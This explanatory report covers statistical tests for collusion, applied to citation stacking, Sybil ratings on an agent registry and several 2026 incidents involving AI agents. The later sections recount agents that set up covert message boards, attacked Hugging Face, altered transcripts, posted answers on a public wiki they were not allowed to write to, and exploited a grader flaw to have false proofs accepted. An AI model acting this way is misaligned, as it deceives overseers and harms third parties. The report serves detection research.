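Mohasel Arjomandi's variant of CIDRE avoids the problem of large donors because it scores recipients one at a time and does not score donors. His data include 30 journals that Clarivate listed for stacking between 2015 and 2023, and this recipient-only test flagged 12 of them. He excluded two of the 12 because he had used them to design the test, which leaves 10 of 28, or 36%. The test flagged 3.4% of all journals with enough citations to examine, so it was about ten times as likely to flag a journal listed for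 stacking as a journal in general. The difference was much smaller for journals that Clarivate had listed for self-citation, as expected, because the test ignores self-citations.

The tenfold figure comes from one fit of the block model and is the most favourable of several. Other fits and size limits gave ratios as low as 5.7. In a stricter version, Mohasel Arjomandi counted only flags that appeared in all seven of his main fits. This caught 9 of the 28 and flagged 2.3% of all journals, but he chose it after seeing the results. In every version, a listed journal counts as caught if the test flagged it in any of the nine years, even if Clarivate acted in a different year.

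Journal size explains part of the difference too. The test can't flag a journal with fewer than 50 citations, and most of the listed journals are medium-sized or large. So Mohasel Arjomandi compared each listed journal with ten others of about the same size that Clarivate had never listed. The test flagged 7.1% of these unlisted journals, so it was about five times as likely to flag a listed journal as an unlisted one of similar size. This estimate is rough because there are so few listed journals, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 10.9.

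A comparison that ignores size can make a useless test look good. *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* compares ordinary journals with journals that two large indexes, Scopus and the Directory of Open Access Journals, had removed. Some measures seemed to separate the two sets well, but only because the journals differed in prominence. When the researchers compared journals of similar size, only the breadth of subjects a journal covers still worked reliably as a measure. It ranked a removed journal above a comparable ordinary one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The recipient-only test kept half of its apparent strength in the same kind of comparison.

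Mohasel Arjomandi also ran simpler rules on the same 28 journals:

| Rule | All journals flagged | Listed journals flagged (of 28) | Ratio to all journals | Ratio to journals of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recipient-only test** | 3.4% | 10 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| **The same, if all seven fits agree** | 2.3% | 9 | 13.9 | 6.9 |
| **The same, without blocks** | 11.6% | 14 | 4.3 | Not reported |
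| **One donor supplies at least 43%** | 3.4% | 3 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| **One donor supplies at least 15% and 50 citations** | 3.0% | 7 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

Without the blocks, the test caught four more listed journals, but only by flagging more than three times as many journals overall.

It is less clear that an investigator needs any null model. The 43% rule caught only three listed journals, but the last rule in the table, which uses just a share and a minimum number of citations, caught seven. The recipient-only test caught four journals that this last rule missed, and the rule caught one that the test missed. That difference could easily be due to chance. Against journals of similar size, the test and the rule did equally well.

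This is encouraging for monitoring agents with short histories, because the simple rule doesn't use blocks, which take years of data to fit. The two methods also flag mostly different journals. Together they would have caught 11 of the 28, while flagging perhaps 5% of all journals.

However, Clarivate's criteria favour both methods, because the company looks for recipients that depend heavily on one donor and the tests measure the same dependence. Neither the list nor the tests would reveal a ring of ten journals that each send 5% of their citations to the next. The test's recall of 10 out of 28 therefore applies only to cases of such heavy dependence, and its recall for citation cartels in general is unknown.

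### Flags that came before the listing

The recipient-only test flagged eight of the listed journals before Clarivate first listed them. The clearest case is *Granular Computing*, which Clarivate listed for 2023. The test flagged it in every year from 2016 to 2020, and in four of those years its largest excessive donor was *Information Sciences*, the donor that Clarivate later named. According to Retraction Watch, the two journals had the same editor-in-chief. The test also flagged two Italian medical journals, *Minerva Medica* and *Panminerva Medica*, three to four years before Clarivate listed them.

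Mohasel Arjomandi already knew which journals Clarivate had listed when he found these flags, so they are less impressive than they look. For a fairer check, he saved his list of flagged journals before he opened Clarivate's lists for 2024 and 2025. Those lists named eight journals for stacking, six of which were in his data. Based on 2022 citations, he had flagged one of the six, the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, which Clarivate listed for 2024.

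One in six is about seven times the 2.3% rate among other journals, but with so few cases it could be luck. The probability of getting at least one hit by chance is 13%, whereas for two it would have been below 1%. The result doesn't count against the test either, because a test that catches a third of such journals would still catch one or none out of six about 35% of the time. His citation data also end in 2023, so the test could not catch a journal whose stacking began in 2024.

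### Missing reference lists

Gaps in the data would do little harm if they were spread evenly. If a fifth of references were missing at random, the donor's citations and the recipient's total would both shrink by about a fifth, so the donor's share would stay roughly the same. The average shortfall can be about that large. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the open database of that name, cites a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications for which OpenAlex had 586 million references and Clarivate's Web of Science had 725 million.

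The gaps in OpenCitations are very uneven because they depend on the publisher. Some publishers don't deposit their papers' reference lists with Crossref, the organisation that registers most scholarly papers. Mohasel Arjomandi found that, among the journals in his audit whose references were absent, the typical one had deposited lists for none of its papers, compared with 96% for the journals whose references were present. If a donor journal's publisher deposits no lists, the journal appears in OpenCitations to cite nothing, even if its papers contain many citations.

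The effect is most obvious for journals that Clarivate had suppressed for citing themselves. Among the 50 journals whose reference lists were in the open data, 36 had a self-citation share within ten percentage points of Clarivate's figure. The seven journals whose lists were missing appeared to have no self-citations, so an auditor who relied on the open data would have cleared them.

Missing reference lists may also exaggerate a journal's dependence on one donor. If the lists of some citing journals are missing, the recipient's citation total shrinks and the remaining donors' shares look larger than they are. According to the editor of the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics*, Clarivate attributed 46% of the journal's counted citations to *Optik*. The journal's recipient score in the open data was 0.83, though other donors may have contributed to that score.

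The same problem would affect outsiders who audit AI agents. A platform's operator could have a complete record of who rated whom, as Clarivate does for citations, but an outside auditor would see only what each operator released. If the agents that inflate others' ratings run on a platform that releases nothing, the agents they rate will appear not to be colluding. Any report that a group shows no sign of collusion should state which agents' records were available.

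Records that don't belong in the network can also distort it. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which pools records of where species occur, registers each download of its data as a publication, with a reference list of the sources used. In 2020 OpenCitations contained more than 220,000 of these downloads. If Mohasel Arjomandi had counted them as citing papers, they would have supplied 99.8% of the citations in the impact factor of *Zootaxa*, a journal of animal classification, and raised that impact factor above 600. He removed the distortion by counting only citations from items published in a journal.

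## What do the tests show where AI agents rate one another?

Since January 2026, anyone has been able to register an AI agent on a public blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and everyone can read) and rate the agents registered there. The ratings form a public network, as citations do. Xiong, Li and colleagues found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) that most accounts that gave ratings shared a funding source with other raters, which suggests that a few people run many of them.

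They found this by tracing money, without comparing the ratings with a null model. A null model like CIDRE's would probably have missed the largest group they describe, because that group wrote three-quarters of all the ratings on its blockchain.

### How the registry works

The registry follows *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a proposed standard designed to let agents from different organisations find each other and decide whom to trust without a central platform. An Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. A Reputation Registry stores the ratings. The standard also provides for a Validation Registry, where independent parties would check an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version by May 2026.

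A rating contains the rated agent's number, the account that gave the rating, a value, and up to two free-text tags such as "quality" or "liveness" (whether the agent responds). The registry keeps no official score, but anyone can request the average rating from a set of reviewers they choose. The simplest choice is to include all reviewers, and that average is the shared metric.

The first draft by De Rossi and colleagues let only registered agents give ratings, and only after the rated agent had authorised them. A later draft on the Ethereum standards site opened ratings to humans. It also warned that authorisation would not stop Sybil identities, accounts that one party controls but presents as independent.

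The contracts now in use don't require authorisation, so any account can rate an agent it has never dealt with. The contracts bar only the agent's own owner and operators from rating it, and an owner can get around this rule by opening a new account.

### Reviewers with a common source of money

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the registry's launch to 13 May 2026. The data cover 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

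A new account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody usually has to send it money first. The researchers identified the first sender for each reviewer. If that sender was also a reviewer, they traced whoever had first funded it. They treated all reviewers with the same original funder as one group, even across blockchains, and flagged them as Sybil identities without using the ratings. They ignored funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) because they regarded these as infrastructure.

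| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Ratings** | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| **Reviewers** | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| **Reviewers flagged** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| **Ratings from flagged reviewers** | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| **Rated agents** | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| **Rated agents with a flagged rating** | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
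| **Rated agents with no valid rating after removal** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Removing the flagged ratings leaves almost no ratings on BSC and Base, and most rated agents there no longer have a score. The effect is much smaller on Ethereum, where most reviewers were flagged but they wrote fewer than half of the ratings.

### How reliable are the flags?

Xiong and colleagues don't report checking how often their rule flags innocent reviewers, and there is reason to think it often does. Many people fund their first account by withdrawing money from a cryptocurrency exchange. The rule ignores smart contracts, but this doesn't exclude exchanges, which commonly pay out from ordinary accounts. Two strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange account would therefore count as one group. The researchers describe no filter for exchanges and no minimum group size, so one such coincidence is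 enough to flag both reviewers.

The share of reviewers flagged also rises with the number of reviewers on each blockchain, from 59.2% of 76 to 73.5% of 618 and 90.6% of 3,073. Coincidences would produce this pattern, because a reviewer is more likely to share an exchange account with somebody when there are more reviewers. But three blockchains are too few to be sure, and manipulation may be more common on Base, where giving a rating is cheapest.

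Payments give another reason for doubt. On Base, the rule flagged 92.6% of the 770 ratings that came with a declared proof of payment, the same share as for ratings without any evidence of a transaction. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs are worth little because the registry doesn't verify them. But they also report that 669 ratings on Base cited a code that led to a real payment. Together, these counts imply that the rule flagged roughly 600 ratings linked to real payments. Those reviewers may have been paying agents they controlled or may have been ordinary customers.

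The behaviour of some groups is much stronger evidence than their funding. Strangers who use the same exchange can share a funding source, but they would not behave like the 80 accounts on Base that one operator funded through the same smart contract. Each account gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them made no transactions afterwards. The full histories of 56 accounts were identical, with eight transactions, then ten ratings, then nothing.

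However, the flagging rule doesn't count smart contracts as funders, so it wouldn't have linked these accounts by their funding on Base. The researchers linked them by tracing the contract's payments back to the operator. The rule therefore seems likely to miss some real groups as well as flag innocent reviewers.

On Ethereum, nine accounts with a common funder gave 90 ratings to three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100, which looks like promotion. The largest group described on BSC is harder to interpret. Its 20 accounts gave 21,863 ratings to 312 agents, including 6,295 within 24 hours, so they were almost certainly automated. But 73% of the ratings were 70, which is an odd score to give an agent you are trying to promote.

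Automated ratings can also be innocent. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examines the first 10,000 registered agents. One account wrote 645 of the 980 ratings these agents received. Its ratings covered 576 agents, and almost all had the tags "liveness" and "trust". The account appears to be a monitoring service that checks whether agents respond, but a test that ranked reviewers by their number of ratings would flag it first. Liu publishes a list of reviewers with unusually concentrated activity but doesn't call any of that activity malicious.

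If the flagged reviewers were mainly inflating scores, removing their ratings should lower them. Xiong and colleagues could compare scores before and after removal only for agents that also had unflagged ratings. The median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, but rose by 9.1 points on BSC and 0.2 on Base. The drop on Ethereum was larger, at 15.9 points, for agents that offered a service, and 81% of the rated agents in this group had flagged ratings. The Ethereum results therefore fit promotion much better than the BSC and Base results do.

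These comparisons are rough because the averages mix different units. On Base, 2,946 ratings tagged "trade" all have the value 0, and 957 tagged "miner-vouch" all have the value 1. Another 730 ratings are revenue figures above 100. Removing a group of ratings can therefore change an agent's score a lot even if all the ratings were honest.

### Are AI models colluding?

Most registered agents don't seem to be working. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. They call these services "live" in their summary, but they classified agents by whether the file declared a service, not by whether the service responded.

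When the study ended, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no link to a file, so a customer would have had no obvious way to find out what they did. This is a good reason to distrust their ratings, regardless of who funded the reviewers.

Other studies of Ethereum also found little sign of agents working together. Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, found that only 19 of the 10,000 agents in Liu's data had a description, a declared service, a rating and a registration on another blockchain. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, reports that about 95% of the agents registered by 9 June 2026 had never received a rating. Ratings came mostly from ordinary accounts and rarely from other registered agents. An AI agent can operate an ordinary account, but the registry doesn't show whether the operator is an agent, a person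 or a simple script.

Ownership is hard to establish too. On Ethereum, the top 1% of accounts own 58.5% of the agents. Ownership looks much more evenly divided on BSC, where the top 1% own 12.1%. But 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC, have essentially the same description, which presents them as trading agents. One person with thousands of accounts could have registered them, or thousands of people could have used the same registration tool.

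The evidence therefore shows that people can manipulate agents' scores and that some almost certainly did, but not that AI models chose to collude. A short script could have run the 80 accounts on Base, and the registry contains no instructions or reasoning from any model that might have been involved.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings in the registry on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026, with 79% of the ratings on Base. The registry had grown to more than 550,000 identities by October, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

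The totals from different studies aren't directly comparable. Jin and colleagues found 11,705 ratings on BSC through a public data service, far fewer than the 29,444 that Xiong and colleagues had already found there in May. Registration counts are also a poor measure of how many agents are in use.

### When one rating is enough

Every citation adds the same amount to the numerator of an impact factor, so a donor journal usually has to give many citations to make a difference. Ratings have values, and a single extreme value can change an average completely. The ERC-8004 contracts accept values up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, Xiong and colleagues show that one more rating can move the average to any target *τ* if its value is

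$$v = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

A cap of 100 on each rating would prevent this, but it would still leave most agents easy to promote because they have so few ratings. The number of additional ratings of 100 needed to reach a target is

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n(\tau - m)}{100 - \tau} \right\rceil$$

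where the brackets mean rounding up. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs just one rating of 100 to reach 90. For ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, the researchers found that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one such rating to reach 90, and that 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer. The median fee for giving a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about 0.3 cents on Base.

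CIDRE would not detect manipulation on this scale, because one to five ratings are far below its minimum of 50 for a group. It also counts citations without giving them values, so it would treat ratings of 100 and −155,000 the same. A test for ratings would have to examine both their number and their values.

### When manipulation becomes the norm

Large groups pose a different problem because their own links help set the baseline against which CIDRE compares them. This does little harm among journals, because cartels appear to be rare there. On BSC, however, flagged reviewers wrote 96% of the ratings. If most of the flags are correct, a null model fitted to those ratings would mainly reflect manipulation.

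The group of 20 reviewers on BSC shows how this could happen. It wrote 21,863 of the 29,444 ratings, or 74%. Suppose that nobody else rated its 312 agents, which would make the group look as suspicious as possible. A null model that considers only size would expect 74% of those agents' ratings to come from the group, simply because it wrote 74% of all ratings:

$$\frac{21{,}863}{29{,}444} \times 21{,}863 \approx 16{,}200$$

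The actual number is only 1.35 times the expected number. If a group writes a share *f* of all ratings and no one else rates its agents, the number of ratings within the group is 1/*f* times the expected number. This ratio is 100 for a group that writes 1% of the ratings, and it falls as the group's share grows, so a group looks less unusual the more of the network it controls.

The same thing happens to individual links. Based on the totals that Xiong and colleagues report, reviewers in this group rated each agent they reviewed about eight times on average. Under the size-only model, the expected number of ratings for a reviewer and an agent of average size within the group is 2.6, which gives eight ratings a p-value of 0.005. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction would count such a link as significant only if about half of all the links in the network had p-values at least as low.

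Adding blocks makes detection harder still. The block model would probably put the 20 reviewers in one block and their 312 agents in another. The expected number of ratings between these blocks would then equal the number observed. In the worked example with journals, the same feature kept an honest pair in a narrow specialty from being flagged, but here it would keep the test from flagging the group.

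| | Group writes 1% of ratings | Group writes 74%, size only | Group writes 74%, with its own blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings from the group to its agents** | 21,863 | 21,863 | 21,863 |
| **Expected number** | 219 | 16,234 | 21,863 |
| **Ratio** | 100 | 1.35 | 1 |
| **Expected weight of an average link** | 1 (the minimum) | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| **p-value of eight ratings** | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.03 |

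Some links in the group are presumably much heavier than average and might still stand out, but the group as a whole would not.

A null model can sometimes flag collusion even when most ratings are dishonest. In a network made up entirely of 100 separate rings, each with 1% of the ratings, the size-only model would find a hundredfold excess in every ring, even though no rating is honest. But it would find the same excess in 100 honest specialties. Adding blocks to the model would remove the false alarms about the specialties but would also hide the rings, because the ratings alone don't show which network is honest.

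One way to improve the test is to combine accounts before looking at their ratings. On average, an agent in the BSC group received about 70 ratings from the group, with about eight (11%) from each reviewer who rated it. Eight ratings and 11% are both below the limits of the simple rule that worked well for journals, which are 50 citations from one donor and 15% of the total from one donor.

If an investigator treats the 20 accounts as a single donor, that donor supplies all 70 ratings and is far above both limits. Even if the 312 agents had also received every other rating on BSC, the 20 accounts would still have supplied 74% of their total. This test doesn't require a null model, but the investigator has to combine the right accounts. If the investigator combines strangers who used the same exchange, the test will flag cartels that don't exist.

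Another option is to fit the null model only to ratings that are known to be honest, but few ratings on ERC-8004 could qualify. Xiong and colleagues found that between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the kind of payment that agents there typically use. Zhang and colleagues don't need an honest majority because they start from a few accounts that they assume are trustworthy, but somebody still has to choose those accounts.

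## What did agents that gamed a shared score leave in the record?

We can't tell from the ratings on ERC-8004 whether any AI model chose to collude. There is little doubt that OpenAI's agents did in two incidents in mid-2026, because they wrote to each other about what they were doing and investigators could read the messages. In both incidents, the shared metric was the score on a test the agents were taking. Each group left a network of thousands of messages, but nobody found either group through network analysis.

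### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It intended each agent to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied their software packages, and the notes grew into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The three investigators, who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI.

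The board mainly attracted agents whose tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by fooling the scorer, the program that grades the attempts, so the agents worked together on tricks that would help all of them. This work led to the attack, because the agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI used no such check, so the answers they had worked out by a forbidden route in the first few hours could have earned full marks.

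Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores but gave the others useful information. These agents resemble donor journals. A test only for suspiciously good results would have missed them.

Many messages named both the sender and the addressee, so an analyst could turn the board into a directed network much like a citation network. The links would need careful weighting, though, because counting entries would mostly measure the size of the files. Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1.2 million entries from the board, and more than a million of these were fragments of some 5,900 files, an average of about 180 entries per file.

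The kinds of messages the agents sent were less suspicious than what the messages said. Of the messages the investigators could classify, 53% passed on information or ideas, 27% were questions or requests, and only 5% were mainly about coordination. Agents allowed to work together might well send a similar mix.

One agent stood out as a coordinator, sending hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. It also influenced agents it never contacted, because recipients often delegated parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that led back to it. The coordinator had taken over the notes of the board's founder, an agent with the same task but a smaller budget. A network would show the two agents as separate nodes, although the coordinator continued the founder's work.

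Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, so an investigator can't simply trust the logs. This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read the material. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one.

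OpenAI had several chances to discover the collusion. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to an earlier ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day.

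Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. Three days later another security alarm led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found evidence linking its own agents to the attack. The company's senior incident staff hadn't recognised the significance of the message board in early July, even though others had already seen it.

### The German wiki

The second group was active before the first, although the public learned of it later. From late May 2026, agents answering timed, multi-round research questions passed on answers by posting them on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers. OpenAI had meant to let the agents read the web but not write to it. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the total at about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names over six weeks.

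The activity came in bursts. The timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) places about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. A null model that assumed a steady rate of editing would flag almost any two agents from that week as suspiciously close in time.

The number of agents that took part is unclear, because an agent could choose a new name whenever it posted and several agents could choose the same one. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". These names made the agents easy to recognise, but a group that wanted to stay hidden could choose other names.

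A volunteer moderator, the first person known to have noticed the posts, found them on 2 June and spent weeks deleting them by hand. OpenAI probably learned of them in June too, because the activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to the company visited the wiki.

Four researchers who call themselves the Nightingale Collective made the case public on 4 September. They told Reuters that they found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. According to Willison, they had asked an AI model what kinds of website agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included early wikis.

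Other people then used the content of the posts to find more sites. One German researcher gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that a group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and much of the evidence had not been independently confirmed. The clues connecting the sites were words, which a test such as CIDRE doesn't use.

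### A test that could only succeed

Murtuza tried to measure the coordination statistically, using data released by the Nightingale Collective. After cleaning, the data contained 13,692 revisions (saved changes to a page) by 3,102 named agents on 4,027 pages. He asked whether different agents edited the same page close together in time more often than chance would explain.

He used a permutation test. He listed pairs of revisions made to the same page within a set time of each other and counted how many pairs came from two different agents. He then shuffled the agents' names among the revisions 2,000 times, counting again after each shuffle, to see how often chance alone gave a count as extreme as the real one.

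The first result's p-value of about 0.0005 was misleading because Murtuza had reused a list from which he had already removed every pair by a single agent. All 2,286,667 pairs left in the list were therefore between different agents, and no shuffle could produce a higher count.

A page with three revisions is enough to show the error. Suppose agent A makes the first two and agent B the third. The revisions form three pairs, one by A alone and two between A and B. If the analyst discards the pair by A alone, both remaining pairs are between different agents. Shuffling the names can leave that count at two or reduce it, but can't raise it. The result would be the same if the agents had never read each other's posts.

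Murtuza noticed the mistake only because the two numbers were identical. The test was worthless, but if he had reported only the p-value, readers would have had little reason to doubt it, because the Nightingale Collective had already shown that the agents were colluding.

### A test that could hardly succeed

For the corrected test, Murtuza listed all pairs of revisions within 24 hours of each other before looking at who had made them. In his main version he kept only agents with at least five revisions and left out eight pages that almost every visitor edited. This left 606 agents and 27,162 pairs. In 24,052 of those pairs (88.55%), the two revisions were by different agents.

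That share is high, but it is lower than in the shuffled data. The result was significant in the opposite direction from the first test, because agents followed their own edits more often than chance would predict. Murtuza's explanation is that agents often built up a long page of links in one sitting. He got the same direction with every minimum number of revisions that he tried:

| Test | Pairs of revisions | Between different agents | Direction of the result |
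|---|---|---|---|
| **First test, with the error** | 2,286,667 | 100% | More between agents than chance |
| **Corrected, all agents** | 61,784 | 94.37% | More by single agents than chance |
| **Corrected, at least 3 revisions** | 42,362 | 91.96% | More by single agents than chance |
| **Corrected, at least 5 revisions** | 27,162 | 88.55% | More by single agents than chance |
| **Corrected, at least 10 revisions** | 9,306 | 78.70% | More by single agents than chance |
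| **At least 5 revisions, with the eight busy pages** | 556,513 | 95.17% | Not reported |

The p-values reveal less than they seem to. If *b* of *N* shuffles are at least as extreme as the real data, the usual formula for a permutation test is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2001, or 0.0004998, for a test of deviations in one direction and 2/2001, or 0.0009995, for a test of deviations in both. Murtuza reports these values for the first test and for his main corrected test. They show only that none of the 2,000 shuffles was as extreme as the real data, not how large the difference was.

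The corrected test also had almost no chance of detecting coordination. If the 606 agents had all made the same number of revisions, two revisions picked at random would come from different agents 99.8% of the time. Coordination could raise this share by at most 0.2 percentage points, while agents that edit a page several times in a row can lower it by far more. Murtuza acknowledges that the test has limited power with so many agents that made similar numbers of revisions.

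If one agent makes ten revisions to a page, and a second agent then reads them and makes ten of its own, the 20 revisions form 190 pairs. Of these, 100 are between the two agents, and 90 are between revisions that the same agent made in one sitting. Only 53% of the pairs are between different agents, far below the 99.8% expected by chance, and this would be true even if the second agent copied everything from the first. The corrected result is therefore no evidence against collusion on the wiki.

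### Busy pages and missing matches

A few nodes can easily dominate such a test. Including the eight pages that Murtuza left out would have raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, about twenty times as many. A page with *n* revisions can produce up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 revisions can produce at most 45. The wiki's welcome page had 2,327 revisions by 342 agents, which could have produced up to 2.7 million pairs if they had all fallen within the time limit. Agents edited such pages because every visitor did, so a pair there is weak evidence of contact between two particular agents.

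At first Murtuza removed these busy pages from every part of his analysis. That was also a mistake, because the welcome page was probably the one that agents kept vandalising and the moderator restored at least nine times. He later excluded them only when counting pairs.

Another error made four rarer kinds of behaviour seem absent from the data. Murtuza had sorted each revision into a single category, using the first rule that matched, and a broad early rule matched most of them. He fixed this by letting a revision belong to several categories.

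Some of the zeros remained because records failed to match. One file included a prefix in page titles and another didn't, so none of the 5,217 recorded deletions matched a page. After the correction, 3,969 did. Murtuza had also removed agents with few revisions before looking for responses to the deletions, which excluded many agents that came back only once to restore something. In the full data, 53 named agents restored deleted pages in 62 revisions. The gaps in the records had made these agents look innocent, as missing reference lists had for donor journals.

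With the deletions matched, Murtuza found that pages averaged 0.6 fewer revisions in the week after a deletion than in the week before. He interprets this as a sign that the deletions discouraged the agents. But the moderator deleted pages that agents had recently edited, so the week before a deletion was likely to be busier anyway.

### What the words added

The text of the revisions was much better evidence of collusion than their timing, but only after Murtuza had read some of it. He first searched for common communication words such as "message", "reply" and "contact", and found them in just 33 revisions. The agents instead wrote about a "relay", a "cohort" and a "timer", numbered the rounds of the test and signed their posts. A search for these terms found 4,320 revisions, or 31.6% of the total.

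This figure estimates how many revisions contain words that suggest relaying, and the share that actually passed on an answer could be higher or lower. Murtuza checked 132 of the revisions he had found and confirmed that each contained at least one of the more reliable terms. The check is partly circular because he had used those terms to find the revisions, and it can't show how many relayed answers the search missed.

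In his data, 62% of all revisions were linked to the previous one, meaning that an agent edited a page directly after a different agent and within 24 hours. Of these linked revisions, 37% contained the language of relaying. His figures imply a share of about 22% for all other revisions, so a link is a real but weak clue to relaying. An investigator who flagged every linked revision would flag most revisions on the wiki, and nearly two-thirds of those flagged would contain no language of relaying.

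### Which null model would have suited the wiki?

Agents with the same question had reason to visit the same pages, and OpenAI may have started many of them at the same time, so they could edit the same page within minutes of each other without copying anything. Murtuza's shuffles did not account for this, because they could assign an agent's name to a revision about any question at any time. A suitable null model would control for the question, roughly as a block model controls for a journal's field.

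Murtuza suggests a method from the study of social networks, the Quadratic Assignment Procedure. It measures how closely two tables agree, where each table has one row and one column for every agent. The first table could record which agents edited a page shortly after which others, and the second which agents gave the same answers. The procedure then reorders the agents in one table thousands of times, moving each agent's row and column together, to see how often the tables agree as closely by chance.

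This would fix two problems with the simpler test. Each agent keeps its whole pattern of links when it moves, so the procedure doesn't treat an agent's hundred links as independent events. The procedure also normally ignores the cells that compare an agent with itself, so long editing sessions by one agent would no longer hide contact between different agents. The analyst could record each meeting of two agents on a page only once, so that two long sessions don't count as a hundred contacts.

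The basic procedure would still give false alarms, because agents with the same question are likely both to meet on a page and to reach the same answer. An extended version, which Murtuza cites but doesn't use, can control for a third table. If that table records which agents had the same question, the test compares how often agents with the same question gave matching answers when they had met and when they hadn't. Shared wrong answers would be stronger evidence of collusion than shared right ones, but they still wouldn't be conclusive, because all the agents may have run on the same model.

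The wiki data don't seem to allow this test. They contain the agents' posts, but an analyst would also need the answers that every agent submitted, including agents that never visited the wiki. OpenAI may have those answers, and its logs might also show which agents opened each page, including agents that never posted.

### The mathematics agents that began to cheat

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* reports that cheating developed among 100 AI agents that were allowed to communicate (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 472*). Google DeepMind's researchers gave the agents 71 mathematical statements to prove and forbade them to cheat. The agents had a public forum, private messages and a shared library. Whenever an automatic grader accepted a proof, the system placed it in the library for every agent to read.

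The agents solved 37 problems correctly in the first 57 minutes. One of them then found a flaw in the grader that let it change the meaning of symbols, so that a difficult statement became trivially true. Within 27 minutes, the grader had marked the other 34 problems as solved. The pace had nearly doubled, although the agents had presumably solved many of the easier problems first. Anyone watching the scores could have noticed something odd without knowing which agents had communicated with each other.

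The cheating spread. Fourteen of the 100 agents cheated, including five that had hesitated at first. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, agents looking for good techniques in the library found the false proofs, worked out the trick and saved it in their own notes. Some concluded from the accepted proofs that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Others gave in because each problem closed once one agent had solved it, and cheating agents were claiming them all.

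All the agents ran on the same model, so some could have discovered the flaw independently. Experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) make copying the more likely explanation. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only a forbidden trick could pass. When the shared record contained no successful cheat, 9% of agents running GPT-4.1 cheated, but a single example raised this to 86%. The effect depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 cases where it saw a teammate's successful cheat.

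Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each. Every agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. In teams of 256 that had nothing to copy, two of the 159 agents Vaid measured cheated, so sharing a model can't explain the difference.

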